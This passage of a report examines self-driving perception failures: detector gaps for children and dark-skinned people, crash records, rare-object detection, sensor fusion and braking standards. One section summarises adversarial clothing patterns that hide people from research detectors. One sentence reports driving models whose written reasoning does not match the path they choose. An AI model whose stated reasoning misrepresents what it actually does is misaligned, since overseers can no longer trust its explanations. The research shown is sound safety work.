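YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for almost the whole gap in the first version. In the later version, their miss rates for dark-skinned people were about a tenth as high, although the number of labelled people had not changed. The team may have used different copies of the models or corrected how it ran or scored them. The later version no longer supports the claim in the original title, and the researchers have replaced the 7.5-point gap they first reported.

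The two studies are also not fully independent, because Li and colleagues used 3,513 skin-tone labels that Wilson's team had collected for BDD100K's training images. Li's team counted a person as detected if the predicted and labelled boxes overlapped by more than half, and on that measure both studies found almost no average difference between skin tones. These results don't rule out an effect of skin tone, because both sets of labels were limited to people who appeared large in the image, and neither study tested a commercial driving system.

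### Children

The gap in miss rates between children and adults changed little in the revision, from 19.7 percentage points to 20.1. In the later version, the eight detectors missed an average of about 44 percent of children and 24 percent of adults. Faster R-CNN was one of the best at finding adults, missing only about 5 percent, but it missed 26 percent of children.

Two people judged from the image whether each pedestrian was a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. They considered only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. In the first version, the detectors missed children more often than adults in all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

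Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, about 3 percent. To check whether this imbalance had distorted the comparison, the team removed adults at random until a fifth remained. The gap stayed close to 20 points.

These miss rates come from research models tested on single images, so they don't measure how likely a real car is to miss a child. But eight detectors erred in the same direction, which is a good reason to ask manufacturers for their own results on children.

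### Size, darkness and training data

A child may be harder to detect because a smaller body fills fewer pixels. Suppose a camera records a 1.7-metre adult standing 20 metres away as 85 pixels tall. A 1.2-metre child at the same distance would be 60 pixels tall and cover about half the area. The adult would shrink to 60 pixels at about 28 metres. If size is the whole explanation, a detector should find the child at 20 metres as reliably as it finds the adult at 28.

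Li and colleagues found that children tended to have smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that missed pedestrians tended to have smaller boxes than detected ones. Size is therefore a likely cause of the gap in detection between children and adults, but these findings don't show how much of the gap it explains. To measure that, the team would have had to compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. Some of the gap might remain in that comparison, because children also have different proportions and may move differently. Even if size explained the whole gap, the car would still be worse at detecting a child than an adult at the distance where it needs to brake.

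Darkness removes detail and reduces the contrast between a person and the background. In principle, this could make people with dark skin harder to detect than people with light skin, though clothes cover most of a pedestrian's body and the colour of the clothes may matter more than skin tone. Wilson and colleagues found the gap between skin tones in daytime images, so darkness could not be its only cause. At night, the detector scored higher on darker-skinned people, but the test set had only 15 of them, too few to draw a conclusion.

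It is uncertain whether darkness widens the gap in detection between children and adults. The four pedestrian detectors, whose overall results did not change between versions of the later study, missed 30 percent of adults and 49 percent of children by day. At night they missed 63 percent of adults and 80 percent of children, so the gap did not widen. It did widen for the four general detectors, but the team later revised those detectors' overall results, and only 71 of the children appeared in night images. The first version also found that the detectors missed women slightly more often than men at night, by an average of 3.5 points, with almost no difference by day.

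Training data could produce a gap in detection between groups in two ways. A detector trained on few examples of a group has less to learn from. Training also usually aims to reduce total error across all examples, so a group with three times as many people has about three times as much influence on the result. In Wilson's training set, lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by about 3.5 to 1.

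Wilson and colleagues tested the second effect by giving errors on darker-skinned people up to ten times their normal weight. With triple weight, the strict score for darker-skinned people rose from 53.5 to 58.3, but the score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Unequal weighting therefore explained little of the gap. They did not add images of darker-skinned people, so they could not tell whether a shortage of examples explained the rest.

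Li's team did not test either effect for children. It removed adults from the test images but did not change the detectors. A developer could separate the causes by training one detector on the usual images and another on images with many more children, then comparing both on children and adults of equal height in pixels, by day and by night. If the extra images improved detection of children even at equal sizes, the original training set was part of the problem.

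### Patterns designed to hide a person

Although the strips in the IIHS test were meant to make people more visible, other researchers have designed clothing with printed patterns that make a detector miss the wearer. Someone nearby would still recognize the wearer as a person, but a detector calculates its confidence score from many small features of an image, including textures that people would ignore. A pattern can add features that the detector associates with something other than a person, which may lower the score below the threshold.

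Researchers usually develop such a pattern against a detector they can examine in detail. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues designed a pattern that allowed for the way fabric creases as someone walks. When a person wore the shirt in front of a camera, it hid them from YOLOv2, a research detector, in 57 percent of cases. The pattern worked 74 percent of the time in digital tests, which left out real-world changes in light, angle and fabric.

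A commercial car is harder to fool. Outsiders cannot normally examine its detector, and a pattern tuned to one model may not work on another that has learned different features. A printed shirt also does not hide the wearer from lidar or radar.

Tests on traffic signs support some of this caution. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some worked every time against a particular function, but they did not carry over well to other systems, and overall success was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason was that commercial systems often keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so hiding it for part of the car's approach is not enough.

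A tracker could protect a pedestrian in a similar way, but less reliably, because a person, unlike a sign, may change direction while the detector has lost them. The sign tests therefore do not show how a production car would respond to a patterned shirt. For now, ordinary safety clothing is the better-documented problem, because production cars have failed to brake for dummies wearing it.

### The Santa Monica collision

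At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes how the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queued in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban SUV. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

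Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she emerged from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The moment of detection is Waymo's claim, but the NTSB also reports that the car braked before impact. This evidence suggests that the perception system worked, unlike Uber's in Tempe, but the SUV had hidden the girl until she was close.

Five days later, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution". The agency noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby during the morning drop-off. It planned to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits. These questions are mainly about planning, since a car can slow down where a child might appear even if it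 hasn't detected one.

The robotaxi was well below the 25 mph limit where it hit the girl, but that spot was only about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, it would cover that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB does not give the robotaxi's speed inside the zone.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. If the car braked steadily from 17 mph and hit the girl at 6 mph, it had covered about 88 percent of its stopping distance when it hit her. A car that began braking equally hard at the same place from 15 mph would have stopped just before reaching her. This simplified calculation leaves out that a slower car would have arrived later, when the girl would have been in a different position.

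Waymo defended the car's response with a computer model in which a fully attentive human driver hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). If that driver also approached at 17 mph and braked at 7 metres per second squared, a 14 mph impact implies that they began braking about 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi, which is a plausible advantage for a computer. But comparing reactions from the same speed does not answer NHTSA's question, because a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have slowed down.

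## What the failures have in common and where they differ

Waymo says its robotaxi in Santa Monica detected the girl as soon as she came into view. In most of the other cases, the software missed something, misclassified it or misjudged what it meant. The quality of the evidence varies widely from case to case.

| Case | Kind of failure | Sensors | Human role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
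| Tempe, 2018 | Misclassification, with tracking history lost | Lidar, radar, cameras | Test operator, not watching | Strong: software log |
| Culver City, 2018 | Missed detection until 0.49 seconds before impact | Camera, radar | Level 2 driver, inattentive | Strong that detection was late, weak on why |
| The other 15 Tesla crashes | Unknown | Cameras, with radar in many | Level 2 drivers | Strong on the drivers, weak on perception |
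| Flashing-light experiment | Missed detection | Cameras | None | Strong for open-source detectors, none for Tesla's |
| Turk and Polk streets, 2023 | Late view of a fire engine and trouble predicting its path | Several kinds, including microphones | No driver | Weak: Cruise's own statement |
| Cruise dragging crash, 2023 | Lost classification, then wrong position | Lidar, cameras | No driver; remote staff connected too late | Strong: vehicle data, partly redacted |
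| Interstate 280, 2026 | Probably scene misreading | Cameras, lidar, radar, microphones | No driver; police blocked the car | Strong on behaviour, weak on cause |
| Reflective-strip test, 2025 | Missed detection or misclassification | Cameras, with radar in two of three cars | None | Strong that two cars did not brake, weak on why |
| Children in street photographs | Missed detection | Cameras | None | Good for research detectors, none for production cars |

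Only the Tempe crash and the Cruise dragging crash have a public record of how the software classified a person from moment to moment. In both, the sensors detected the pedestrian well before impact. The software then failed to keep track of which way she was walking in the Tempe crash and where she was lying in the Cruise crash. If the other crashes were similar, improving the sensors would matter less than improving how the software uses their data. But the Culver City log records no detection until the last half-second, which suggests that crash was different.

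In Tempe and in the Tesla crashes, someone behind the wheel was supposed to catch the error and didn't. In two of the robotaxi cases, on Interstate 280 and in Austin, police officers had to step in instead.

### Rare objects and misleading averages

Detectors learn from labelled examples, and the datasets that researchers share contain few examples of emergency vehicles and police officers. *nuScenes* (2019) describes one of the most widely used datasets, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore with 23 classes of object. The most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest. In *Panoptic nuScenes* (2021), a later extension, cars and adult pedestrians are among the most common classes, while police vehicles and ambulances are among the rarest.

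*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) defines a common class in nuScenes as one with more than 50,000 labelled examples and a rare class as one with fewer than 5,000. Emergency vehicles, police officers, children and strollers are all rare classes.

Even these counts overstate the variety of vehicles, because the labels come from video. nuScenes has labels for about 40 images from each 20-second scene, so a police car that stays in view throughout is labeled about 40 times. At that rate, 4,000 labels could represent as few as 100 vehicles.

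Other public datasets have similar gaps. The street images that Li's team used included few children, and Feldman and colleagues found few night images of emergency vehicles with their lights on. According to Ma and colleagues, KITTI, an older driving dataset, and Waymo's public dataset label only three common classes, so neither helps with rare ones. These gaps limit what researchers can test, but they don't show what a Tesla or a Waymo has learned, because carmakers train on private collections that may be much larger.

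A detector can score well on common objects and still fail on rare ones. Ma and colleagues have since extended their comparison to detectors published in 2026, including CCF, which uses cameras and lidar. CCF's mean average precision was 79.8 out of 100 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. This score is an average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

When a test pools all its examples, the rare ones barely affect the result. In a test with 990 ordinary adults and 10 police officers, a detector that finds 95 percent of the adults and none of the officers still finds 94 percent of the people. The standard nuScenes test merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one class called "pedestrian", so a detector loses no points if it can't tell an officer from a passer-by.

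Results for these classes look much worse when they are scored separately. Ma's team developed the best method in the comparison, which scored 28.0 on emergency vehicles and 16.1 on police officers. Several earlier methods scored below 8 on both.

Detectors usually mistake a rare object for the most common object of a similar kind, such as an emergency vehicle for a car or a police officer for an ordinary adult. Vo, Vo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemLT3D* that an officer in a reflective vest can look just like a construction worker, and that a police car looks like any other car from some angles.

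Ma and colleagues argue that detecting an object but misclassifying it is better than missing it, and they propose a score that gives partial credit for a misclassification. This is reasonable when the software mistakes a child for an adult, since the car should brake for either. It is less reasonable for the patrol cars on Interstate 280, if the Waymo mistook them for ordinary cars, because drivers may normally overtake a slow car but not a police blockade.

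### Objects that are not on the list

A detector can report only the classes on its list. Many classifiers convert their raw scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. Suppose the list contains only cars, pedestrians and bicycles, and a horse-drawn cart appears. If the cart's raw scores for those classes are 2, 1 and 0.5, the standard formula converts them to 63, 23 and 14 percent, and the software reports a car. Other detectors give each class its own yes-or-no score. They don't have to choose a class, but the cart may score below the threshold for all three and go unreported.

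Researchers sometimes remove an important class themselves by merging it into another. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) merged emergency vehicles into "car" to simplify the list of classes, then used about 203,000 labelled cars from nuScenes for training. A detector trained this way cannot label a police car as one, however many appear in its training images. *SalienDet* (2023), a study of how to detect unfamiliar objects, merged the same classes, so its tests treated police cars as familiar.

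An extra class for unknown objects helps only if the car responds sensibly to objects in that class. Uber's software treated anything in its "other" class as stationary. Cruise's software took the safer approach of treating an unidentified object in the road as a possible person.

Researchers are now trying to measure how unfamiliar an object is. *DriveOSS* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that do this using lidar, with or without camera images. Each method gives every lidar point a score for how likely it is to belong to an unknown object. The simplest method subtracts the classifier's highest share from 100 percent, so the cart, whose highest share was 63 percent, would score 37 percent. This method fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. If the classifier had given the cart a 98 percent share for "car", the cart would have scored only 2 percent and been treated as familiar.

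In another approach, the software learns what typical examples of each known class look like, then flags points that resemble none of them. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) uses this method, which needs no examples of unknown objects in training. It reports that earlier lidar methods struggled to pick out unknown objects and that few lidar datasets exist for testing them. To make more, the researchers added computer-generated objects to real lidar scans. Good results on these scans may not apply to real debris or a person lying in the road, because generated objects may reflect laser pulses differently.

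One of the benchmark's measures is the share of ordinary points that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to find 95 percent of the points on unknown objects. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points, of which 100 belong to a ladder lying in the road. If the method wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary points, it flags 95 points on the ladder and 999 elsewhere. Software could discard many of the false ones because they are scattered, but a cluster of them may look like a real obstacle.

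### The cost of false alarms

False alarms are a problem for every detector in these cases because harmless objects far outnumber real hazards. Suppose a car passes 1,000 harmless objects an hour, such as signs, bridges and parked cars, and wrongly brakes for one in 100,000. Suppose also that it meets a blocked lane once every 10,000 hours. In that time, it passes 10 million harmless objects and brakes for 100 of them. Even if it also brakes for the blocked lane, it brakes unnecessarily 100 times for each time it needs to.

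If the owner drives an hour a day, the car will brake needlessly about every three months and meet a blocked lane once in 27 years. The owner will notice the false alarms but may never find out whether the car can stop for a fire engine. But if the manufacturer has 100,000 such cars on the road, together they will brake needlessly about 1,000 times a day and meet about 10 blocked lanes. For needless brakings to be no more frequent than necessary ones, the manufacturer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to one in 10 million.

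Uber's one-second braking delay and Tesla's requirement that camera and radar agree make sense as attempts to reduce false alarms, but both weakened the response to real hazards.

This trade-off depends heavily on how the software combines two sensors. In the next table, each sensor detects 95 percent of blocked lanes and raises a false alarm for one harmless object in 100,000, and the two sensors' errors are independent.

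| Rule for braking | Blocked lanes detected | False alarms in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 95% | 100 |
| Either sensor is enough | 99.75% | About 200 |
| Both sensors must agree | 90.25% | 0.001 |

Requiring both the camera and the radar to detect an obstacle almost eliminates false alarms but doubles the number of missed obstacles. Real results would be less extreme, because one cause can produce errors in both sensors. For example, both may register a bridge beyond a dip in the road as an obstacle.

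Ma and colleagues use a rule that avoids this all-or-nothing choice. When camera and lidar assign the same class, their software combines the two probabilities:

combined score ∝ camera probability × lidar probability ÷ prior probability of the class

The prior is the probability of the class before any sensor data is considered. Suppose 1 percent of detected vehicles are emergency vehicles, and for one vehicle the probability is 40 percent based on the camera and 30 percent based on lidar. Neither would pass a threshold of 50 percent, but together they give about 97 percent, because each is independent evidence that raises the probability far above 1 percent. The formula assumes that the sensors' errors are independent once the class is known. Ma's team acknowledges that this may not hold exactly, and it adjusts the priors to get the best test scores instead of using true frequencies.

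### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, while Waymo's also carry lidar and radar. The best argument for cameras alone is that the cars in these cases had to recognise emergency lights, police markings and hand signals, which are all meant for human eyes. A camera records their colour and detail. Lidar measures a patrol car's shape precisely, but shape doesn't distinguish an unmarked patrol car from an ordinary car.

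Vo and colleagues argue that cameras are much cheaper than lidar and easier to fit to a large fleet, while systems that combine sensors take more computing time and must keep the signals synchronised. A cheaper system on more cars should also record more rare events, which is useful when a blocked lane occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving. Extra sensors can also interfere with each other, as Uber and Volvo feared their radars would.

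Ma and colleagues provide some support for this view. When they replaced their camera detector's output with perfectly labelled boxes and kept the lidar detector the same, the score for rare classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6. Most of the system's errors were therefore in recognising objects in the image, and more lidar would not fix them.

The argument for using several kinds of sensor is that their weaknesses differ. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a review of the field, argues that when one kind degrades, the others can still detect an obstacle. Ma's comparison also supports using several kinds. Its first three rows show the newest detector of each type, and the last row shows the team's own method.

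| Sensors | Detector | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | DenseBEV | 54.9 | 4.7 |
| Lidar | FSHNet | 79.2 | 3.3 |
| Cameras and lidar | CCF | 79.8 | 9.2 |
| Cameras and lidar | Ma and colleagues' method | 80.7 | 29.2 |

Lidar alone did little better than cameras alone on rare classes. In this pairing it did slightly worse, although an older lidar detector reached 10.6. The large gain came from combining the two well, using lidar to locate each object and the camera to identify it whenever their classifications differed.

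These scores are not a fair test of Tesla's system, because the detectors were trained on nuScenes, which contains less than six hours of driving. The scoring also requires a detection to be within a few metres or less of the object's true position, so a camera that recognises a fire engine but misjudges its distance gets no credit. But a large error in distance is a serious fault in a car that has to decide when to brake.

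The cases give limited help in settling the dispute:

- Tempe favours lidar and radar, which detected the pedestrian in the dark well before she became visible in the forward camera's recording.
- Culver City is not a test of cameras alone, because the car had radar.
- The flashing-light experiment exposed a weakness in cameras that radar does not share, but it did not test Tesla's software.
- NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility is the most direct evidence against cameras alone.
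- The Cruise car did not lack sensors, since a side camera had the woman's legs in view, but its software did not make good use of them.

On balance, this evidence suggests that using several sensors helps a car detect that something is in the way, especially at night. It is much weaker evidence that they help the car recognise what the object is or what it means. Jalopnik notes that Waymo's cars carry sensors that Tesla doesn't try to match, yet a Waymo car still tried to pass the police on Interstate 280. Another lidar would have measured the patrol cars' positions more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown that they had closed the road.

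### Newer models in rare scenes

Some developers hope that models trained on huge collections of images and text will recognise what driving datasets rarely contain. For objects, this works to some extent. *FOMO-3D* (2026) combines lidar with OWL, a detector that learned to match images with words before it was used for driving. In Ma's comparison, FOMO-3D scored 27.6 on rare classes, three times as high as CCF, and almost the same as CCF on common ones. Replacing OWL with a detector trained on ordinary driving images worsened the results on rare classes, so the improvement came largely from OWL's broader training.

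The benefit for a camera-only system was smaller. Vo and colleagues used CLIP, another model trained on images and text, to teach a detector how classes differ. This raised the detector's average score across 18 classes from 27.0 to 29.6 but slowed it from about 32 to 29 frames per second.

Recognising a police car is only part of understanding a roadblock. *WOD-E2E*, a dataset Waymo released in 2025 to test end-to-end driving models, addresses the rest. Its 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in all, show situations that each occur in less than 0.03 percent of driving. Waymo created the dataset because existing tests consisted mainly of ordinary traffic.

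These situations are hard to score because there may be several good responses. A car that meets a closed road could wait or turn round. Earlier tests measured how far the model's path was from the one the recorded car took, so a model that turned round would score badly if the recorded car had waited. Waymo's score instead compares the path with the preferences of human raters. But the test still uses recordings, so the model's choice doesn't affect what happens next. For example, the test could not show a patrol car swerving to block a robotaxi that tries to pass.

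Even datasets of rare situations contain far more examples of some situations than of others. *nuReasoning* (2026) has 20,000 human-checked clips, and roadworks make up a large share of them. Only 0.4 percent of the clips, about 80, have a difficulty score of 9 or 10. A model trained on this dataset could learn a good deal about traffic cones but very little about police blockades.

Some newer models also write out their reasoning before choosing a path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (March 2026) reports a mismatch between the two. A model might write that it should stay behind the patrol cars and then choose a path past them. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the car will behave sensibly.

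Fine-tuning (further training) on driving data can also make a general model forget things it learned earlier. Most of that data shows ordinary traffic, so the model may lose knowledge of unusual scenes. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) provides a benchmark for this forgetting, made up of 1,000 hand-checked scenes with rare elements. To find these scenes, it used a language model to list the elements in each scene, such as vehicles and road features, then gave each element a higher score the fewer scenes it appeared in.

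Broader training clearly improves the recognition of rare objects in these studies. It remains unproven whether it also helps a car respond correctly at a police scene, because the studies use recorded driving and none reports results from a robotaxi at such a scene.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

The cases described so far were chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often robotaxis fail. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same places.

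Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions that led to a reported injury, which were 96 percent less frequent. Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. Waymo supplied the mileage data and its employees did the analysis, but the crash reports came from NHTSA's public database, so others can check much of the work.

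Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study released as a preprint from IIHS. They read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The last column divides Waymo's rate by the human rate, so a figure below 1 means fewer crashes for Waymo.

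| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate relative to humans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Rear-ended another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall reduction of 68 percent is well supported, but the results for pedestrians and cyclists are not, because their ranges include both large reductions and increases. Results also varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but a crash rate 4 percent higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

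The low rate of rear-ending other vehicles is encouraging, given how many Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. It also appears in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of every company that files reports with NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car struck the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck it. Human drivers struck the vehicle ahead as often as they were struck from behind.

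These studies rely on reports that the companies write about their own crashes. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. This suggests that the companies' wording can obscure which vehicle hit the other. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result, but Teoh and colleagues identified the striking vehicle from the descriptions.

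Empty cars also make robotaxis look safer. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could be hurt. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's data, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. For driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap.

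The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not mean that a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. Waymo's results also do not apply to Tesla's driver assistance or to other robotaxis. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. It reports that its driverless mileage had grown to 271.3 million by June 2026, almost five times the distance in the peer-reviewed comparison.

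The IIHS study counted only crashes. That is its most important limitation for robotaxis at emergency scenes, because a robotaxi can block an ambulance or drive through an armed arrest without crashing. The study also left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

A comparison based on crashes would count none of the incidents behind California's freeway ban of November 2026. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It cited the attempt to pass the police on Interstate 280 and three robotaxis that had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in all its US markets. It said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. On Interstate 280, the police blocked the car before it could hit anyone.

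## Tests proposed or required before release

The United States has no federal driving test for self-driving cars, so Waymo did not have to pass one before its cars used Interstate 280. Federal safety standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA can later buy a vehicle and test it. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars, but no federal standard covers how these cars must behave at a roadblock.

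Several tests and standards cover part of the problem. They differ in whether they can reveal a missed detection, a misclassification or a misread scene.

| Test or standard | What it examines | How a vehicle passes | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 (US law) | Automatic braking on a test track | It avoids the target in every required test | Missed detection or misclassification, but not which |
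| Euro NCAP (European ratings) | Automatic braking and other safety features | No pass mark; it earns points towards a star rating | Missed detection or misclassification, but not which |
| ISO 21448 | The developer's search for situations its design cannot handle | The remaining risk meets a target the developer has set | All three, if the developer looks for them |
| UL 4600 | The developer's written argument that the vehicle is safe | An independent assessor accepts the argument and evidence | All three, if the argument covers them |
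| UN Regulation No. 185 | The developer's argument, safety management and test results | A national authority approves it | All three, depending on the scenes tested |

### Braking tests on a track

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, its standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent with a vehicle, at speeds up to 90 mph, or with a pedestrian, at speeds up to 45 mph.

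The car must apply its brakes at speeds up to 45 mph. The track tests, in which it must avoid the dummy completely, have a slightly lower top speed.

| Pedestrian dummy | Lighting | Highest test speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | Day and night | 60 km/h (37 mph) |
| Adult running from the left | Day | 60 km/h (37 mph) |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | Day | 50 km/h (31 mph) |
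| Adult standing in the car's path | Day and night | 55 km/h (34 mph) |
| Adult walking along the car's path | Day and night | 65 km/h (40 mph) |

The night tests take place in near-total darkness, some with low beams and some with high beams. The standard also includes checks for needless braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. Without these checks, a manufacturer could pass by making its software brake for almost anything.

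None of the FMVSS 127 tests includes an emergency vehicle with its lights on, reflective clothing or a person lying down. The vehicle target resembles an ordinary small car, and the pedestrian dummies are upright and plainly dressed. A car could therefore meet the standard and still fail to brake for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, as two cars did in the IIHS test. The standard tests braking for a stationary vehicle, the basic problem in Culver City, but it does not reproduce the "cut-out" that happened there, in which the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed the stopped one.

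NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets a compliance date of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, but the 2029 date stands until NHTSA makes the change final. The proposal would give small manufacturers until 2032, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown problems at high speeds and in low light.

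Carmakers have also challenged the standard in court. Their main US trade group argues that avoiding a vehicle at up to 62 mph is unrealistic and that braking would become erratic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The poor results in low light support the manufacturers' claim that the standard is hard to meet, but they show why the night tests are needed.

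NHTSA also runs a ratings programme for new cars. It had planned to add pedestrian braking tests for 2026 models but postponed them by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that rates cars sold in Europe, tests whether cars brake for pedestrians. In some tests, a dummy crosses from either side, runs out from behind parked cars or walks along the lane. In others, the car is turning or reversing. Some tests take place at night, and cars in the crossing tests have typically travelled at up to 60 km/h. A car can earn partial credit for slowing before it hits the dummy, so a good overall rating does not mean that it avoided every dummy.

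In 2026, Euro NCAP reorganised its rating into four parts, including crash avoidance. It now also gives credit for robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when testers change the standard conditions. This could expose software that recognises only the usual dummy. But the standard pedestrian scenarios still use upright figures and do not include a person lying in the road, a worker in reflective clothing or an emergency vehicle with flashing lights. Euro NCAP's separate assessment of driver-assistance systems has included a cut-out test with a car-shaped target.

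### ISO 21448 and a police roadblock

A car can pass every braking test and still drive past a police blockade, because braking tests don't require it to identify why other vehicles have stopped. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, gives developers a method for finding such gaps. It covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, including harm caused by inadequate specifications or performance.

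The insufficiency may be in the specification, for example if it omits the rule that a weaving patrol car means "stay behind". It may also be in the system's performance, for example if the specification includes that rule but the detector cannot recognise a patrol car without flashing lights. The standard calls the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency a triggering condition.

A developer could apply the method to a roadblock like the one on Interstate 280 as follows:

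1. Define the correct behaviour, which is to stay behind the patrol cars until they let traffic through.
2. Identify the possible harm. A car that gets past could hit workers on the road ahead.
3. List triggering conditions, such as patrol cars with their lights off or a lane that opens briefly as they weave.
4. Test the car under those conditions, then change the software or keep the car off freeways if it fails.
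5. Search for other roadblocks that the team has not thought of, using road data, simulation and advice from police.

The standard divides situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. These examples are invented.

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Stops for a patrol car parked across the road with its lights on | Tries to pass when weaving patrol cars leave a gap |
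| Unknown to the developer | Stops for mounted police closing a bridge, which nobody has tested | Drives on when police tape comes loose and falls |

The aim is to reduce both kinds of unsafe situation until the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that knows its car tries to pass weaving patrol cars can fix the software and test the result. The loose tape is harder to deal with because no one has thought to test it, so the developer can only look for such situations and estimate how many remain.

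ISO 21448 does not set a maximum failure rate for roadblocks. Each developer sets its own target and must justify it, so two companies could follow the standard and accept different levels of risk.

In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA described driverless cars' interference with emergency crews as a "functional insufficiency", according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). The term means that the design was inadequate even if every component worked, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss each incident as a rare edge case.

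### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for judging a developer's whole safety case for an autonomous product. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting of UL 4600.

A developer that claims its car will not enter a road closed by police could divide this into four smaller claims: the car detects the vehicles and officers, recognises them as police, identifies which part of the road they have closed, and stays out of it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A detector's results on police cars could support the claim about recognition but would not show that the car can identify the closed part of the road.

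An assessor then looks for gaps in the evidence. If every police car in the test images had a lit roof bar, the evidence would not cover unmarked cars or patrol cars with their lights off. If the tests used only daytime images, the evidence would not cover Phoenix-style tape at night. The developer could collect more evidence, change the car or narrow the claim.

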